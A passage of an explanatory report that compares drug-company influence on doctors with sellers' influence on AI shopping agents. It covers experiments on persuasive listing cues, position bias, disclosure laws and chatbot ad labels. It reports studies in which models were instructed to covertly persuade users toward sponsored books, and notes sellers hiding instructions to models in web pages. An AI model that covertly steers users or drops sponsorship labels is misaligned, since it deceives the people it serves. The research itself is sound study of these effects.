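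| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 1.4 | 9.7 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more easily swayed than people. The evidence is strong for ratings but mixed for persuasive lines. In the ordinary pairs, the only fair comparison with people, nine of the 17 models responded less to the added line than people did, although some of those differences are too small to be meaningful. The largest effects come from the pairs with identical ratings and prices, which the human participants never saw. The human sample was also small, at 30 people, and their responses to ratings and prices were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

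An agent that knows little else about two kettles has good reason to buy the one with higher customer ratings. But Cherep and colleagues argue that ratings often match objective tests of quality poorly, so an agent shouldn't treat them as nearly decisive. They also found that the size of a product's advantage mattered surprisingly little. Most models were only modestly more likely to choose the cheaper product when the other cost twice as much than when the price gap was small.

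The models seem to apply simple rules in order. GPT-5 and o3 mostly bought the product with the better rating. When the ratings were equal, they bought the cheaper one, and when the prices were equal too, the added line often determined their choice. This fits the formula from the first section, in which a small push changes the choice only when two options have almost the same score. Near ties are common in online shopping, where a search for phone chargers can return dozens that are nearly identical.

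The wording made a large difference. A claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a well-known review site, had the biggest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller line. The free item is a real benefit, so an agent that responds to it may be serving its user well. A Wirecutter recommendation is also useful information if it exists, but the agents in these trials had no way to check whether it did.

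Cherep and colleagues also told some agents a little about the user. Agents told that the user "highly values recommendations from experts" bought the recommended product almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. The recommendation had almost no effect on agents told that the user distrusted experts. An agent can therefore treat a user's casual remark as a strict rule, and a seller who guesses the remark correctly can write the listing to match.

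### Pricing a cue

Cherep and colleagues count how often an added line wins. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure how much extra the agent will pay because of it, using a method they call price-equivalent auditing. They take two products that match on price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add a cue to one of them. They then raise that product's price until the agent chooses it only half the time. The premium at that point is the cue's price-equivalent:

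PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

Here g is the price premium of the product with the cue, in percent, and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses that product at that premium. Because models favor certain positions, the product with the cue comes first in half of the trials. The cue also appears equally often on each product, in case the model prefers one of them for some other reason.

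The test used six pairings of headphones. In one, the invented Aeris ANC-700 and Voltic Studio One both cost $129.99 and have 4.4 stars from 4,400 ratings. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials, 24 for each pairing. The researchers then raised that product's price by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%, running another 144 trials at each step. To estimate the premium at which GPT-4o would choose the product half the time, they drew a straight line between the results at the two steps on either side of that point. For example, if GPT-4o had chosen it 53% of the time at a 12% premium and 33% at 18%, the estimate would be 12.9%.

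The actual result was also 12.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9% to 17.1%. On a $130 pair of headphones, a seller who adds this sentence can charge up to about $17 more and still win at least half of the choices against an identical product. The user pays the difference and gets nothing for it, unless the product's popularity is worth something in itself.

The 12.9% is an average over six product pairs whose results varied a lot. For the two $129.99 headphones it was 10.0%, or $13, while for two wired studio headphones the model still chose the one with the cue when it cost 26% more. The figure also ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% across four wordings of the model's instructions that meant the same thing. Buecheler and colleagues advise trusting the rough size and ranking of the results but not the exact percentages.

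The best-seller claim was still worth 10.6% when the rival product's listing had a dull sentence of similar length, about an identification code on its housing, so the effect doesn't come just from making the listing longer.

### What choice rates miss

At equal prices, several very different sentences look equally powerful. These are the results for GPT-4o and headphones:

| Sentence added to the listing | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
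|---|---|---|
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% |

When two pairs of headphones were otherwise identical, GPT-4o chose the pair with a printed serial number 99% of the time, but a 2% difference in price was enough to outweigh the serial number. Even a slight preference can decide between otherwise identical products, so an auditor who only counted choices would wrongly conclude that a serial number persuades the model about as well as an expert does. Running more trials at equal prices wouldn't reveal the difference between the two, because the choice rate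 can't go above 100%.

The most striking results from ABxLab have the same problem. If a line of text makes an agent choose a product 50 percentage points more often over an alternative with the same rating and price, it may still do so when the product is 20% more expensive, or only when it is 2% more expensive.

Choice rates can even rank cues in the wrong order. In the last row of the table, the rival's listing stated the same fact as a loss, "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the positive version 72% of the time, less often than it chose the scarce product, yet the positive wording was worth about 14 times as much as the scarcity cue.

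This happens partly because some cues make the model's choices less sensitive to price. With no cue on either product, each extra percentage point of price lowered the log-odds of choosing the more expensive one by about 1.1. With the best-seller claim the drop was about 0.3, and with the positive framing it was about 0.1. Buecheler and colleagues compare a cue to a hidden discount. This is a useful way to express the size of its effect, but a real discount wouldn't make the agent less sensitive to price.

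### Differences between models

A sentence that changes one model's choice may have no effect on another's. The first four columns of figures are price-equivalents in percent. The last column shows how often the model bought a product that cost 10% more than an identical one, with no cue on either.

| Model | Best seller, 10,000 customers | Expert recommendation | Scarcity | Positive framing | Bought the dearer twin |
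|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 or less | 7.6 | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Nova Micro | over 110 | 1.9 | 1.2 | over 110 | 44% |

Readers need the last column to interpret the others. In the simplest version of the model, the price-equivalent equals δ/λ, where δ is the cue's pull and λ is the agent's sensitivity to price. A pull of 2 gives a price-equivalent of 2% if λ is 1 and 10% if λ is 0.2. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-selling headphones at more than double the price, but it hardly reacts to price, so its result is better evidence of poor shopping than of an unusually strong pull from best-seller status.

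Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, was sensitive to price. At equal prices it chose the expert-recommended product 75% of the time, but a price difference of 1.6% was enough to cancel the effect. This sensitivity protects the user from paying too much, but not from getting a worse product at the same price, because the claim can still decide that choice. Claude's average also hides a lot of variation. Its price-equivalent for the best-seller claim was 1.8% overall, but the median of the six pairs was 10.0%.

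The effect of some cues depends on small details of wording. For GPT-4o, "recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while "recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%. The claim evidently has more effect when the expertise is relevant to the product, but it does not seem to require any evidence that the experts exist.

Framing also affects agents only in some cases. GPT-4o treated "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers" the same, and did likewise with ratings of 4.8 out of 5 and 9.6 out of 10. It responded strongly only when the same fact was presented as a gain instead of a loss, and Llama 3.3 70B didn't respond even to that. None of these shopping tests covers the relative risk figures that sales representatives use to influence doctors, which are a different kind of framing. There is some evidence of framing effects outside shopping. In an experiment that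 Buecheler and colleagues cite, GPT-4 admitted 78.0% of applicants to a university program when asked whether to reject them, and 37.5% when asked whether to admit them.

The researchers also tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most of the cues had little effect on it, but the claim of 100,000 customers had a price-equivalent of 15.4%. The price-equivalent of the milder best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when Jev received the product details as a structured data object instead of ordinary text. An agent that buys through a commerce protocol may therefore respond to a listing differently from one that reads the shop's web page, even if both use the same model.

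### Position

People mostly look at the top of a list of search results, while agents can read the whole list. In a study separate from their work on sponsored labels, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with field data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents inspected more listings than people did. They were also less likely to inspect listings further down, but the drop was smaller than for people. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Language models are known to overlook material in the middle of long inputs.

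A listing's position affected the final choice mainly when the models did little reasoning. More reasoning reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that showed one. Providers therefore have some control over the bias, but more reasoning takes more computing. A provider that runs its free service on a low reasoning setting to save money would also make placement more valuable to sellers.

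The other experiments found larger position effects, but the best position varied. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it appeared in the bottom right corner of the page and about five times as often when it appeared in the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner gave only half of that increase. When the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, like one a shop might send to an agent, Claude and GPT-4.1 favored the first item, but Gemini favored the third. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect.

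In ABxLab, most models tended to choose the product they had viewed second when the ratings were equal. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the first, which also explains why no added line changed its choice. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first product in 56% of all trials, and in about 65% when the cues were weak. When it saw the products in a screenshot and the prices were equal, it chose the first every time.

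They also measured the value of position by raising the price of the first of two identical products. Being first offset a price increase of 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. Nova Micro still preferred the first product when it cost 80% more. For price-sensitive models, the first position in a list of two is therefore worth much less than a good sentence. Position was worth far more in ACES, which showed eight products on a page, probably because the agent has more listings to overlook.

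An agent that always picks the first product can look unbiased in a careless test. If the product with the cue is listed first in half of the trials, this agent chooses it in exactly half of them, just like an agent that compares the two products and finds them equal.

### Which sales tactics work on agents

Scarcity messages, a standard way to hurry human shoppers, mostly fail on agents. Their price-equivalent was at most 2% on every model for which the method gave a usable result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the scarce product only 19% of the time when prices were equal. A low-stock warning gives a person a reason to buy now, but an agent told to buy today already has to do so. However, Buecheler and colleagues tested only one scarcity sentence for most of these results. A user who needs two of something might also reasonably want the agent to notice that stock is low.

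Vague praise doesn't help much either. "A popular choice" was worth 2% or less for all six models that engaged with the task, and "A product that people love" was worth about 1% for GPT-4o. Labels that reveal advertising make agents slightly less likely to choose a product.

Claims that resemble evidence, such as a number of customers, a named review site, a relevant kind of expert or the platform's own endorsement, do much better. This is roughly how a careful shopper should respond, since 10,000 customers are better evidence than an adjective, but sellers can easily invent such claims. In the social proof series on GPT-4o, the price-equivalent rose from 1.3% for "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to 12.9% for the best-seller claim with 10,000 customers and 21.4% for 100,000. A dishonest seller can therefore gain a lot by inflating the number, and the models in these experiments couldn't look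 anything up.

So agents can be harder to fool than people with some tactics and easier with others. A shopper who has seen many advertisements may hardly notice the words "best seller". An agent reads every word of every listing, and when it has little other information, one plausible claim can determine what it chooses. The agent is then like a doctor who has heard about a new drug only from a sales representative, except that the doctor knows the information comes from a salesperson.

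Still, not every response to a cue is a mistake. If the headphones really are the best-selling model, the user may want to know. The clearest evidence of a mistake comes from the framing tests, in which both listings stated the same fact, and from the serial number. The best-seller results mix useful information with undue influence, and no experiment has yet separated them.

Pictures can have similar effects. In later work on models that read images, Cherep and colleagues repeatedly used an image editor to make small, realistic changes to product photos, keeping the versions that models chose. The edited photos consistently shifted the models' choices and also influenced people's. Sellers can also hide instructions to the model in a web page, which is an attack on the software rather than persuasion.

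### Differences from persuading doctors

A sales representative gets a few minutes with a doctor and can't repeat the conversation with different wording. The drug company learns whether the visit worked only later, from prescription records. A seller who wants to influence an AI agent can often pay to use the same model and test different wordings on it first. Buecheler and colleagues ran all 13 of their headphone tests on GPT-4o in one day, collecting nearly 15,000 choices.

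They also showed how a seller could use the results. For each of five pairs of headphones, they tried nine cues on GPT-4o, kept the one with the highest price-equivalent, and measured it again in fresh trials to check that the first result wasn't luck. The winning cue was always some form of expert recommendation, and it had an effect 13.3 percentage points larger than the average of the nine. A seller could also combine cues, because the effects of social proof, authority and scarcity roughly added up when they appeared in the same listing, though six pairs of products were too few to rule out moderate interactions.

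Rewriting the rest of a description also helps, but less. Twelve truthful versions of one description, with the same facts and cues, had price-equivalents from 2.3% to 8.0%.

A seller's test won't match the real purchase exactly, because the shopping agent has a system prompt that the seller can't see, as well as the user's request and perhaps a history of earlier purchases. But the test only needs to rank the seller's candidate sentences in about the right order, and on GPT-4o the order of the four social proof claims stayed the same under every change of instruction.

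Persuading an AI model also has a much wider effect than persuading a doctor. A representative who wins over a cardiologist gains that doctor's patients and some of their colleagues' patients. Doctors differ in training, habits and temperament, so a sales talk that persuades one will fail with another. But millions of users can share one AI model, and their agents will tend to respond to the same sentence in the same way. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of prominent AI agents, found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models.

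Suppose 100,000 people ask for similar headphones, and the best pair is slightly better than a rival. If 100,000 different human advisers were choosing, a slightly better description of the rival would sway only those who already rated the two about equal. If one model is choosing, the margin is nearly the same every time, so the new description may change almost none of the purchases or almost all of them. Differences between users' requests reduce this effect, since the model compares the headphones differently for someone who mentions comfort than for someone who mentions battery life. But many requests are short, and the experiments suggest that models apply the same few rules when users don't state their preferences.

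There are signs of this concentration. In ACES, agents often bought a few favorite products in a category and never bought some of the others. The AI newsletter Latent Space asked leading models for recommendations in 161 product categories, and in 28 of them all the models had the same first choice. They could have agreed simply because one product in each of those categories is clearly the best.

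The seller's advantage may not last. A drug representative can build on a friendship with a doctor for years, but a provider can replace an AI model overnight. ACES found that a model update could drastically change products' market shares even when nothing in the shop had changed. A cue that helps sales can also start to hurt them when a shop's customers switch to a different agent. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 81% of the time.

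Sellers and auditors will therefore have to keep testing, and large sellers can spread the cost over more sales. Most of the price-equivalents come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was instructed in those tests to answer only "Left" or "Right", without reasoning first. Wadi and Ma's results suggest that a model allowed to reason would depend less on position. Reasoning may not help as much with wording. The agents in ABxLab wrote out their reasoning before every action, and many still chose the product with the added line.

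## What disclosure of payments changes

A disclosure rule requires someone to reveal a payment but doesn't ban it. US laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public have had mixed effects on prescribing, and few patients know what their doctor receives. In the largest experiment on AI shopping, when a chatbot promoted a product, labeling it "Sponsored" made little difference to what people chose.

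### Who reads a disclosure

Lawmakers usually intend disclosure to help the principal, who in medicine is the patient. A patient who learns that the maker of Xarelto pays her cardiologist can ask about other blood thinners or see a different doctor. She can also discount the recommendation, but she won't know by how much. In the formula from the first section, disclosure reveals m, the payment, but not w, the weight the doctor gives it, so she can't tell whether a $500 fee decided the choice or made no difference.

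The intermediary can react to disclosure before any patient reads about the payments. A doctor who would be embarrassed to appear on a public list may turn down the lunch, which reduces m.

Regulators, insurers and researchers can use the disclosures to look for patterns across thousands of doctors, as in the large studies of meals and fees described earlier. A company may also raise disclosure as a defense in court. Drug companies can use the lists to see which doctors their rivals are paying.

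### The Sunshine Act and Open Payments

Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in 2010. Companies began recording payments under it in August 2013. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, first published them in September 2014 in a database called Open Payments.

The law, in the Social Security Administration's *Transparency Reports and Reporting of Physician Ownership or Investment Interests*, requires companies that make drugs, devices and medical supplies covered by federal health programs to report what they give to physicians and teaching hospitals. A later amendment added nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians. Each record names the recipient and gives the amount, date, kind of payment (such as food, travel or consulting) and any related drug or device. Companies must also report doctors' ownership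 stakes, except publicly traded shares. Recipients get at least 45 days to check the records before CMS publishes them.

CMS's *Data Overview* (2026) shows that 1,833 companies reported 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion for 2025. CMS's figure for 2024 was $13.18 billion. Of the 2025 total, $9.50 billion was for research and $1.25 billion was ownership interests. The remaining $3.92 billion was "general payments", which include meals, travel and speaking fees. The records cover 667,898 physicians and 362,261 other clinicians.

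The disclosure law exempts free samples and small payments, which are some of the inducements that matter most to sales representatives. CMS's *Data Collection* sets the 2026 threshold at $13.82 per payment, unless the year's total exceeds $138.13. A company could therefore buy a doctor ten $13 lunches in a year and report none of them. The typical meal whose effect Agha and Zeltzer measured also cost $13.

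The fines are small for a large drug company. The maximum is $150,000 a year for careless omissions and $1 million a year for deliberate ones, before adjustment for inflation.

### Prescribing after disclosure

Several states passed disclosure laws before Congress did, so researchers could compare them with states that had none, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. If prescriptions of a drug fall by 10% in a state with a new law and by 6% in similar states without one, researchers attribute the extra 4 percentage points to the law. This works only if nothing else changed in that state at the same time.

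Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2012), whose study Psychiatric News summarizes, examined whether disclosure laws that took effect in Maine and West Virginia in 2004 changed prescribing of statins and SSRI antidepressants. They compared Maine with New Hampshire and Rhode Island, and West Virginia with Kentucky and Delaware. In Maine, brand-name prescriptions fell by 0.8% to 5.3% relative to the comparison states, and the researchers called the law's effects negligible. They found no significant change in West Virginia.

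These were weak tests of public disclosure. Neither state told patients what an individual doctor had received, so doctors had no reason to fear being named. *From symbolism to substance*, a comparison of the state laws by Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), notes that Maine published only combined totals and that West Virginia's reports didn't identify physicians.

Massachusetts went much further in 2009. Companies had to report every payment of $50 or more with the recipient's name, and the state published the reports in a searchable database. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) covers 262 drugs prescribed by 5,730 physicians in Massachusetts and four other states over 48 months. Brand-name prescriptions fell significantly in Massachusetts relative to the other states, mainly among doctors who had prescribed many brand-name drugs before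 the law. The fall began before the state released any data, so patients reading the database can't have caused it. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed their habits to avoid appearing biased.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, using figures from a slightly smaller sample, puts the fall at about 4%, or 135,000 prescriptions over two years. It reports that the doctors who accepted the most money after the law took effect did not change their prescribing significantly. This is compatible with the result for heavy prescribers, because a heavy prescriber who gave up company lunches would no longer be among the doctors who accepted the most. Drugs that had been on sale for a year or less were less affected than older ones. If doctors had been losing useful information, new drugs should have been affected most.

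A second study of the same law found a much bigger effect. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) used an insurer's records to compare doctors in Massachusetts counties on the state border with doctors just across it. Prescriptions fell for all three types of drug studied: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* reports that brand-name prescriptions fell by 31% to 56%, depending on the type of drug.

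It is hard to believe that disclosure had so large an effect. Agha and Zeltzer estimated that payments of all kinds had raised prescriptions of new blood thinners by 23%, so abolishing every payment would have cut them by only about 19%. The drugs differ, but publishing payments should not reduce prescriptions two or three times as much as abolishing them would. The 4% figure is easier to accept, though it may not be due to disclosure alone, because the Massachusetts law also banned some gifts and restricted meals. Difference-in-differences can't separate the effects of rules that started together.

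### What drug companies did with the data

If disclosure works by embarrassing doctors, payments should fall. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, tested this by comparing states with and without their own disclosure laws when the federal database went online. They followed $100 million in payments from the makers of 16 diabetes brands to 50,000 physicians over 29 months. On average, monthly payments did not change significantly, but they may have risen for more expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily.

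In the Fuqua School of Business' *What Happens When Drug Company Payments to Doctors Go Public?*, Guo says the increase happened because companies could now see which doctors their competitors were paying, when and for what, and moved money toward the doctors who brought in the most sales. This is plausible, but the study measured payments, not how sales managers used the database.

Two studies by Cheng, Duan and Zhou reached different results about which payments disclosure laws affect. In the later one, travel payments in Maryland fell by 44% relative to Massachusetts after the federal law, while meal payments showed no clear difference. Cheng and colleagues infer that Massachusetts' own law had already cut travel payments there. But *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) compared Massachusetts with its neighbors and found a difference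 in the number of doctors receiving meals, not in travel. Both studies used yearly totals from four companies, so each comparison rests on between eight and 16 data points, and the choice of comparison state can easily change the result.

Disclosure has certainly not made payments rare. In 2014 about 625,000 physicians received one, somewhat fewer than the number with payment records for 2025.

### Whether patients look

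Before Open Payments went online, Pham-Kanter and colleagues asked US adults what they knew about industry payments to doctors. They matched the answers with payment records and found that about 65% had seen a doctor in the past year who had taken industry money, but only 5% knew whether their own doctor had.

Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, repeated the survey two years after the payment data were published. The share of people who knew that the information was public had risen by about 10 percentage points, but the share who knew whether their own doctor had taken payments had not risen significantly. To use the information, a patient would have to know that the database exists, search for the doctor's name and decide what a $90 total from a drug company means, and few people do this before an appointment.

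Publishing payments may also affect patients who never look up what their doctor received. In related work by Kanter and colleagues, described by Relias Media, national disclosure reduced trust in physicians generally, including those with no industry ties. Kanter suggests that doctors without ties should say so in the waiting room or on a website.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

A patient who learns about a payment may still get worse advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this in an experiment where students guessed the value of coins in a jar.

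Some students, the estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance, guessed what the coins were worth and earned more for an accurate guess. The others were advisers, who got a better look at the jar and sent the estimator a suggested value. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed high, just as a drug company's consultant may gain from a prescription whether or not it suits the patient. The researchers told the estimators about this arrangement in only one of these two groups, and the advisers in that group knew the estimators had been told.

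These are the averages, rounded to the nearest dollar:

| Adviser earned more for | Estimator told? | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess | No | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more skeptical. They guessed about $6 below the advice when they knew about the conflict, compared with about $3 when they didn't. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, which was more than the extra $3 the estimators subtracted. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and advisers earned more.

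Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behavior. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who wants the estimator to guess $20, and expects the estimator to subtract $4 from the advice, suggests $24. The other is moral licensing, in which people feel freer to act selfishly after doing something that seems honest. Once the estimator has been warned, the adviser may feel that exaggerating is fair.

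In later experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A patient could therefore be worse off hearing a disclosure face to face in the consulting room than reading it at home.

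The main objection to Cain and colleagues' experiment is that its advisers, unlike a doctor offered lunch, couldn't refuse the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose how they were paid, and many more avoided the conflict when they would have to disclose it. The advisers in Cain's experiment were also students who were strangers to the estimators and had no reputation to protect, and the estimators couldn't get a second opinion.

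The evidence from Massachusetts fits this reply fairly well. If moral licensing were the main effect of publishing doctors' payments, brand-name prescriptions should have risen, but both studies found that they fell. But the doctors who kept taking large payments, who have the strongest conflicts, didn't improve. Disclosure seems to help mostly by leading some intermediaries to turn money down.

An AI agent can't turn down sellers' money, because its provider makes that decision. Disclosure might shame a provider into refusing the money, or into keeping ads separate from answers, as OpenAI says it does. If the provider takes the money anyway, its users, like Cain's estimators, have to correct for a bias of unknown size.

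### Labels on a chatbot's recommendations

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people can make that correction. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers and asked each to pick one book from a catalog of 5,495. The software randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

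Two of the chat conditions had no disclosure. In one, the model placed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In a third condition, the model also tried to persuade people, but they got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In a fourth, the researchers told the model to hide its attempts to persuade.

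After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favored. The last column of the table shows the share of the books each person named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
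| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chance alone would give 20%. Moving from search to chat made little difference, but instructing the model to persuade nearly tripled the rate compared with search. All five models had similar effects.

The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Given the margins of error, the true reduction might be as large as 12 points, but even then sponsored books would be chosen far more often than their share would predict. Salvi and colleagues ran the labeled condition about three weeks after the unlabeled one, with newly recruited people, so small differences between the two deserve little weight.

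Labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, but a group that had been told in advance still scored only a little over a third of the maximum. One likely reason is that much of the persuasion concerned the four books without a sponsor. People who see "Sponsored" next to one title can't tell from the label that the chatbot undersold the others. The models added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them in a flat sentence or two, and the conversations where they did this most were the most likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book.

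Models told to hide their persuasion used these methods less and persuaded fewer users. They still sold far more sponsored books than placement alone, and only 14.6% of their users reported noticing any bias. A provider that wanted to avoid complaints might accept being less persuasive.

The human advisers in Cain's study exaggerated more after disclosure, but the language models used almost the same techniques with labels as without, so there was no sign of moral licensing. The models did occasionally present sponsorship as a sign of quality. Training might bring them closer to the human pattern, since a model rewarded for selling to skeptical users could learn to exaggerate to overcome their skepticism. Nobody appears to have tested this.

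The harm to these readers was probably small. Participants could give up their book for $1 in cash, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. When Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, including the one with labels. People evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels. A similar push toward a loan or an insurance policy could do far more harm.

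An earlier experiment found that people often miss ad labels in chat. Tang, Sun and colleagues (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, with undisclosed ads in its answers, or with similar ads and a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. People rated answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, but they trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed its ads. A provider that labels its ads honestly may therefore look worse than a competitor that hides them, much as doctors lose trust when their payments become public.

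### Ads in the tools that agents call

In these experiments a person could at least see the label, but when an agent calls an outside tool, the model receives the label first. In a November 2026 census of public MCP servers, Pouryousef and colleagues measured how often such tools carry ads and labels.

Of 101,363 servers that answered, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. When the researchers sent harmless queries to the tools, 226 servers returned ads. Only 52 of the 122,656 packages that run on the user's own computer had ads.

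Tool operators inserted the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers. There are 173 confirmed advertising networks for AI agents, but only ten servers mentioned one in their descriptions. The researchers couldn't tell who had inserted 42% of the ads, so the networks' true share may be larger.

The researchers checked 6,499 ads for five kinds of disclosure: an explicit sponsored label, the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship and a separation from unpaid results. Only 9.3% of the ads carried the label, and 42% had none of the five. About 65% of the links hid their destination, usually behind a redirect on the operator's own site, so an agent would have to open the link to learn which shop it led to.

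Many operators put more effort into targeting than into disclosure. The ads changed substantially when a query shifted from a general question to a request to buy on the same subject, but each tool's disclosures stayed the same. Ordinary ad blockers don't help much, since the main public blocklist recognized only 4.5% of the ad links.

These numbers count servers without accounting for how much each one is used. One popular shopping tool could show more ads than hundreds of obscure ones. The researchers also couldn't check for ads on almost 160,000 servers that require a login.

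### A label that only the model reads

Advertising law relies on the buyer seeing the label. In the United States, according to Pouryousef and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires disclosures to be clear and conspicuous. In the European Union, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires that people be able to recognize an ad, tell who is behind it and learn why they are seeing it. That article applies to online platforms, and it is doubtful that every small tool operator counts as one.

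Suppose a price comparison tool returns a pair of headphones marked "[Sponsored]", and the agent tells its user that they are the best pair under $150. The tool's operator labeled the ad, but the user never saw the label. The model may have dropped it only because it was summarizing, though models with a reason to favor a sponsor often leave the sponsorship out. The agent's provider may have received no money and known nothing about the ad. Rules written for web pages, where the same company places the ad and controls how it looks, don't settle who is at fault.

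If the agent also completes the purchase, only the model reads the sponsorship label. Shopping agents tend to slightly penalize products labeled as sponsored, which gives operators a reason to leave labels off, because an unlabeled ad avoids that penalty.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose a machine-readable mark on each paid item that a tool returns. The mark would include a sponsored flag, the advertiser, the reason for selecting the item, the commercial relationship and the link's real destination. The app in which the user talks to the agent would read the mark directly and display it beside the item, whatever the model wrote. They favor putting the mark in the protocol because so many operators insert their own ads, and a standard adopted only by advertising networks would miss those ads.

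The mark solves the problem of getting the label to users, but it still depends on operators to declare their ads. Auditors could catch some undeclared ads by looking for affiliate codes in links that carry no mark. The mark may also change few choices if users respond to it as they did to the labels in Salvi's experiment. It is more promising as a signal that software can act on. An app could hide paid items, or refuse to buy one until the user approves, and neither would require the user to notice a label or guess how much to distrust the advice.

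Researchers and regulators would need more than this mark, because it doesn't include the amount paid. Open Payments lets them match a $13 lunch to a doctor's later prescriptions. There appears to be no comparable public record of what sellers pay AI providers and tool operators, so outsiders can't yet match those payments to what the agents recommend.

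## Limits on seller access, and independent advice

When US teaching hospitals restricted gifts and visits from sales representatives, the promoted drugs lost about 9% of their market share. Most of the hospitals where prescribing clearly changed had also set up ways to enforce their rules. Visits from independent educators also improve prescribing, by about 5 percentage points in a typical trial. Comparable measures for AI agents include removing sellers' prose, shuffling the options and adding a sentence to the user's request. Several of these measures worked in experiments, but mostly with small models and artificial choices. Some also discard information the buyer needs.

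### Nineteen medical centers

Disclosure does not stop the lunch or the sales talk. Between 2006 and 2012, some academic medical centers, which combine a hospital with a medical school, restricted both. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,126 doctors at 19 of these centers with 24,593 similar doctors who worked under no such policy. The study covered 16.1 million prescriptions for 262 drugs in eight classes. It measured each drug's monthly share of a doctor's prescriptions in its class, and compared how that share changed in the two groups after a center's policy began.

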